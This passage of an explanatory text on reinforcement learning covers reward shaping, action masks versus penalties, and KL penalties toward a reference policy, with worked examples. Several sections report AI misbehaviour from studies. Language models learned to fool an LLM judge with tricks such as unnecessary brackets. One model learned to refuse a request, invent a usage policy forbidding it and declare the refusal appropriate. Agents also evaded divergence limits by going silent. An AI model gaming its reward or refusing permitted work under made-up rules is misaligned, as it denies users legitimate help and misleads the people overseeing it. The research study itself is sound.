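In both tasks, the agent would have done better without the language model's help, although the results varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the rewards. Some were based on a misunderstanding of the simulator, such as what its actions or data meant. Others kept giving the agent bonuses whether or not it completed the task, the same problem as in the bicycle example.

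Shaping was far more useful in a larger version of DoorKey, where agents without it succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Success rose to 97.6% when Wang and colleagues had the model revise its reward up to three times, after short training runs and automatic checks for common faults. Much of the benefit may come from telling the model about these faults. When Wang and colleagues gave the same warnings to models that wrote the reward in one attempt, revision had no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons.

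The result also depended heavily on which reward the model wrote. In the larger DoorKey, the standard deviation of success rates was 47.5 percentage points between rewards, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same reward. A designer who trains one agent on one reward therefore learns little about how well the model's next reward would work.

Reward shaping has no general failure rate, because the rate varies so much with the task and with what counts as failure. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automated search to find rewards for training a language model to reason. Of the 50 rewards found, 3 led to much worse results than the basic reward alone. One gave a large bonus for correct answers with very little reasoning, and the trained model got 1,270 of 1,319 answers wrong. Another was meant to stop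 the model from copying the correct answer, and penalized it if that answer appeared in its reasoning. The model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guessed.

None of the rewards in Wang and colleagues' study had to be potential-based. A safer approach is to have the language model score states and use the scores as potentials. Potentials can change during training, so a designer can improve them as the agent learns. If they do change, the agent must score each state when it enters it and use the same score when it leaves, a condition that Devlin and Kudenko established in 2012 and that Efthymiadis and colleagues mention.

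*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes such a method and claims that wrong scores can never change the best policy. The researchers tested four sets of potentials in a problem with three states, including one set with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward. The best policy stayed the same each time. But one set gave every state a potential of 1, including the end state, which breaks the rule about end states. The check didn't reveal this error because it favoured the policy that was already best.

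The method also has a flaw that this check couldn't detect, because the small problem had no subgoals. In the full method, the language model scores how close a state is to the agent's current subgoal g, and the added reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). These rewards cancel as long as the subgoal stays the same. When the agent completes g and moves on to a new subgoal h, the next reward subtracts Φ(s′, h) where it should subtract Φ(s′, g), which leaves a surplus of

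γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, h)]

If a completed subgoal scores 1 and a new one scores 0, the agent keeps a bonus of γ for every subgoal it completes. A plan with unnecessary subgoals could then make a detour more rewarding than the direct route. The designer can restore the guarantee by scoring s′ for the new subgoal h in both rewards.

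## Forbidding actions compared with penalising them

Potential-based shaping leaves every policy available, so it can't reliably keep a robot from hitting walls. The designer can instead forbid the actions that lead to a collision or add a penalty for colliding. A penalty is easier to write because the designer only has to detect a collision, while forbidding actions requires knowing beforehand which ones would cause it.

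### Actions that cannot lead into a wall

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), Singh, Barto and colleagues built this knowledge into the actions. Their simulated robot had to learn the fastest way to a goal without touching the walls. They gave it two ready-made controllers, each of which steers it safely to the goal, and it learned only how to mix them.

Both controllers follow a kind of height map, calculated from the positions of the walls and the goal. The map has no hollows along the way, so a robot that always heads downhill can't get stuck before the goal. Near a wall, the Dirichlet controller moves straight away from it and the Neumann controller moves along it. In each state s, the robot chooses a number k(s) between 0 and 1 and moves in the direction

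[1 − k(s)] π_D(s) + k(s) π_N(s)

where π_D and π_N are the directions of the two controllers. Suppose the robot is next to a wall on its left. The Dirichlet direction is one unit to the right, (1, 0), and the Neumann direction is one unit forward, (0, 1). With k = 0.7 the robot moves along (0.3, 0.7). No permitted k makes the first number negative, so the robot can't steer into the wall, whatever it has learned. This also holds while it explores, because a random k is still between 0 and 1.

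The robot could still stop short of the goal if the controllers pointed in opposite directions and k cancelled them out, as k = 0.5 does for (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Singh and colleagues note that the program can check for this and prevent it.

The guarantee assumes that the walls don't move, that the designer knows their positions, and that the robot can change direction instantly. The simulated robot had a maximum acceleration, so it didn't meet the last condition. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then doesn't strictly hold, though the design still reduces the risk.

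They compared this robot with one that chose its own accelerations, in a building with two rooms and a corridor. The unrestricted robot needed more than 20,000 trials to perform as well as the mixing robot did after 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6% better. If both robots had nearly finished learning, that 6% is a rough measure of V* − V*(permitted), the value lost to the constraint.

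### A penalty of 5 and a gain of 8

When an agent chooses from a list of actions, the designer can use an action mask, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Many agents use a neural network that gives each action a score z and then converts the scores to probabilities. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write the masked version as

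π(a | s) = ν(s, a) exp(z_a) / Σ ν(s, b) exp(z_b)

where ν is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum is over all actions b. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four equally good actions, each with a probability of 25%. To forbid one, the program replaces its score with −100,000,000. The other three then have a probability of 33% each, and the probability of the forbidden action is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. This is true from the first step of training.

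A penalty only makes the forbidden action less valuable. Suppose the action gains 8 more than the best permitted one and the penalty is 5. The agent is still 3 better off taking the action, so the best policy is to break the rule and pay. More training makes the agent more likely to find this policy. To make obedience the best policy, the penalty p must satisfy

p > Q(s, a) − max Q(s, b)

in every state s where action a is forbidden. Here Q is the value, before the penalty, of taking an action once and then following the best permitted policy, and the maximum is over the permitted actions b. The designer rarely knows these values before training.

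Even a large penalty doesn't stop an agent from trying the penalised action. An ε-greedy agent with four actions and an ε of 0.1 would take that action at random in 2.5% of its moves, even after learning that it is a bad choice.

### Penalties that stop an agent from learning the task

A designer can't just set a very large penalty, because it may discourage the agent from exploring. Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game in which the agent has to harvest resources. At each step the agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares contain a unit it can command. Some agents had a mask over the choice of squares, and others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid order. The table shows average returns over four training runs, with the best of the four penalties chosen for each map.

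| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | Return with mask | Return with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 |
| 24×24 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.5 |

On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 1 learned to avoid invalid squares but didn't learn the task, and they harvested nothing. Invalid orders were useless in this game, so the experiment mainly measures wasted effort and doesn't test what happens when breaking a rule increases the agent's reward.

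Zabounidis and colleagues found another way that learning without a mask can fail. In Craftax, the survival game that Gallego also used, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent without a mask tries it elsewhere, gains nothing and lowers the action's score. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, the score also falls for staircases the agent hasn't reached yet. The probability of descending on a staircase fell from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000 within the first 50 million frames. A mask prevents this because a masked action has no effect on the update.

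However, an agent trained with a mask may never learn which actions are forbidden. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the true mask after training, returns in Craftax fell from between 30 and 46 to −0.9. The drop was smaller in the strategy game, where Huang and Ontañón measured returns of 17 to 34 without the mask. A designer who relies on a mask therefore has to keep it running as long as the agent is in use.

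Masking can be difficult if a simulator supplies the mask and the real world doesn't. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents to predict the mask from their observations. Their best agent scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 48.8 with the true one. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is enough for good play but not for a designer who needs an absolute prohibition.

### Searching for rare collections of words

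Butbaia, Orland and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra*, used masks in a search where almost every attempt fails. The problem comes from algebra, but one can describe it with words. Take an alphabet of n letters and collect some words of d different letters, ignoring the order of the letters. Two words are neighbours if they differ in one letter, so ab is a neighbour of bc, and bc is a neighbour of cd. The diameter of a collection is the number of steps between its two most distant words, which is 2 for ab, bc and cd. The agent has to find a collection that meets two conditions:

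- The diameter is greater than d.
- Between any two words there is a path that uses only the letters in those two words.

The conditions conflict, because the second requires many connections and each new connection can create a shortcut. No collection of two-letter words meets both, and collections of longer words that do are extremely rare. Mathematicians want to find them because of a conjecture by Gil Kalai about how large the diameter can become. With ten letters and seven-letter words, there are 120 words and 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible collections.

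The agent adds or removes one word at a time. Butbaia and colleagues divided the search into two options that always run in the same order. The first builds a "spine", a chain of words with a diameter greater than d. The second adds words until the collection meets the path condition too. Each option has its own mask:

- While building the spine, the agent may take only steps that increase the diameter and keep the collection connected: diam(now) < diam(next) < ∞.
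- While completing the collection, it may take only steps that keep the diameter above d: diam(next) > d.

To apply a mask, the program has to compute the diameter of the collection that each possible step would produce. This takes 120 tests per decision with 120 words, and would take 3,432 with seven-letter words from a 14-letter alphabet. Butbaia and colleagues consider this computation unavoidable and spread the tests over several processor cores. A penalty takes much less computation, because the program only needs the diameter of the collection the agent produced.

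Butbaia and colleagues also have a proof that the second mask doesn't block any solution, which designers of masks for robots rarely have. The proof starts with a chain from a finished solution that is the shortest path between two words more than d steps apart, then adds the missing words one by one. If an added word created a shortcut that the mask forbids, the shortcut would still be in the finished solution, and the chain wouldn't be the shortest path. The agent can therefore reach the solution using only permitted steps.

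The table shows the number of solutions found per 10,000 steps. SAC is a standard learning algorithm, used here without masks. The baseline builds its spine by choosing at random among the permitted steps.

| Letters per word | SAC, no mask | Baseline, masked | Trained agent, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 203 | 1,080 |
| 5 | 0 | 15.5 | 874 |
| 6 | 0 | 6.6 | 678 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.9 | 316 |

The baseline and the trained agent use the same fixed search to complete their spines, so the difference between them comes from learning to build better spines. The difference between SAC and the baseline isn't due to the masks alone, because the baseline also works in two stages and its second-stage search uses a count of the remaining obstacles as a guide.

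Butbaia and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing the spine mask with an adaptive penalty, which changes in size during training according to how often the agent breaks the rule. This removes the need to guess the right size in advance. The agents learned to satisfy the constraint, but they found solutions no faster than the baseline, which chose its permitted steps at random. They also built other shapes, such as branching trees and loops with a tail. A different kind of adaptive penalty might do better.

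### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer who can't list the forbidden actions may still have an example of acceptable behaviour. The softest kind of restriction uses that example as a reference policy and penalises the agent for departing from it. Developers often train language models this way. A reward model scores the responses, and the reference policy is the language model as it was before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the objective as

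maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π is from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the agent ever does something the reference policy never does.

Suppose the reference policy takes a bad action 1% of the time, and the action gains 8 more than any other. An agent that always takes it has a divergence from the reference of log 100, or about 4.6, so with β = 1 the penalty is smaller than the gain. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It takes the bad action 97% of the time with β = 1 and 7% of the time with β = 4. No value of β brings this below 1%, the reference policy's own rate,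 whereas a mask would reduce it to zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that the best policy keeps some probability of bad outputs if the reference has any.

A large error in the reward can also overwhelm the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors, where a reward model overrates a few outputs by huge amounts.

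### Why closeness to an imitation may not be enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The reference policy is usually only an imitation of the people the designer trusts. Suppose these people never do X, but the imitator gives X a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule X out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted people. A reward-seeking agent can then make X much more common.

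They prove that this can happen even with an ideal imitator, one that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to simple ones. The argument goes as follows:

1. For every explanation there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The event hasn't happened yet, so no data can distinguish the two. The twin has less weight only because it takes longer to describe.
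3. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then behaves like the twin has a total divergence of at most about 20 × log 2, or 14, however long it continues.

This limit holds however carefully the trusted people behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

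Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a chat in which the agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral, an ordinary language model, wrote a student's. Mixtral also served as the reference policy. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student sounded. They first tried a fixed penalty for diverging from the reference policy, but it became "swamped and ignored" once the agent found a rewarding strategy. They then strictly limited the agent's total divergence to either 10 or 20 per conversation.

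The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student often said nothing in return, which gave a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its allowance at the start. Staying silent afterwards used little more of it, presumably because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. A limit of 10 allows behaviour that the reference policy shows in about one conversation in 22,000. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above those of the agent with a limit of 10 in 85% of comparisons, and above those of the agent with a limit of 20 in 89%.

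Longer conversations with the same limit had a lower divergence per word, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend watching the total divergence rather than the average per word. The experiment shows that an agent can reach a simple, unwanted behaviour with little divergence, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, because Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator.

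Their proposed solution is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and an agent whose divergence from the imitator is finite can never take that action. When they wrote, nobody knew a practical way to build such an imitator for a large model.

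### What later experiments found

Later studies disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics and used another language model to judge the answers. The table shows how many test problems the models solved after training.

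| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge, for example with unnecessary brackets. The KL penalty helped the larger model greatly, but gradient regularization worked better for both models. Gradient regularization steers training away from solutions where a small change to the model would sharply change the reward, because tricks that fool a judge tend to be solutions of this kind. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead of a judge, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's result from 52.1% to 44.2%. Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers have stopped using the KL penalty for such tasks.

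Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that adding a KL penalty didn't improve their models' performance. In their main experiments, which had no KL penalty, one model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. These responses earned high scores even from stronger judges.

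The benefit of a KL penalty seems to depend on how easily the agent can exploit the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, but the agent did better without it when the reward model was trained to give cautious scores.

Penalties for specific behaviours can also work if they are kept up to date. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model read responses during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually worsened results on outside tests. Adding the penalties improved those results and allowed training to continue for longer. But a habit has to appear in training before the language model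 can write a penalty for it.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A mask wouldn't have been a good substitute for those penalties, because it applies to single actions and can't by itself guarantee a good result from a series of them. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and bad counselling can consist entirely of harmless words. In the algebra search, every permitted step made the spine longer, but Butbaia and colleagues found that far fewer than 1% of randomly built spines could become solutions.

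Permitted actions can also leave the agent with no safe choice. Suppose a robot can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second, and a mask forbids any action that would hit a wall within the next second. After speeding up from rest for four seconds, the robot reaches 4 metres per second and needs 8 metres to stop. If a wall is 5 metres ahead, the robot will crash even if it brakes at once, although the mask allowed every action it took. The emergency-brake clause in the driving program would fail in the same way if it took effect too late. To prevent this, the mask must forbid any action after which the robot could no longer stop in time, which requires an accurate model of how the robot moves.

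Other harms build up gradually. If a mask stops a purchasing agent from spending more than £100 at a time, the agent can still make fifty purchases of £90 and spend £4,500. The designer can solve this by including the total spent in the state and forbidding any purchase that would exceed a budget. Gallego's filter could protect reserves of coal this way because the game tracks what the character is carrying. But this works only for harms that the designer has thought of and can measure before the agent acts. A penalty can apply to the total afterwards, whichever purchases caused it, but the agent will still overspend if the purchases are worth more to it than the penalty.
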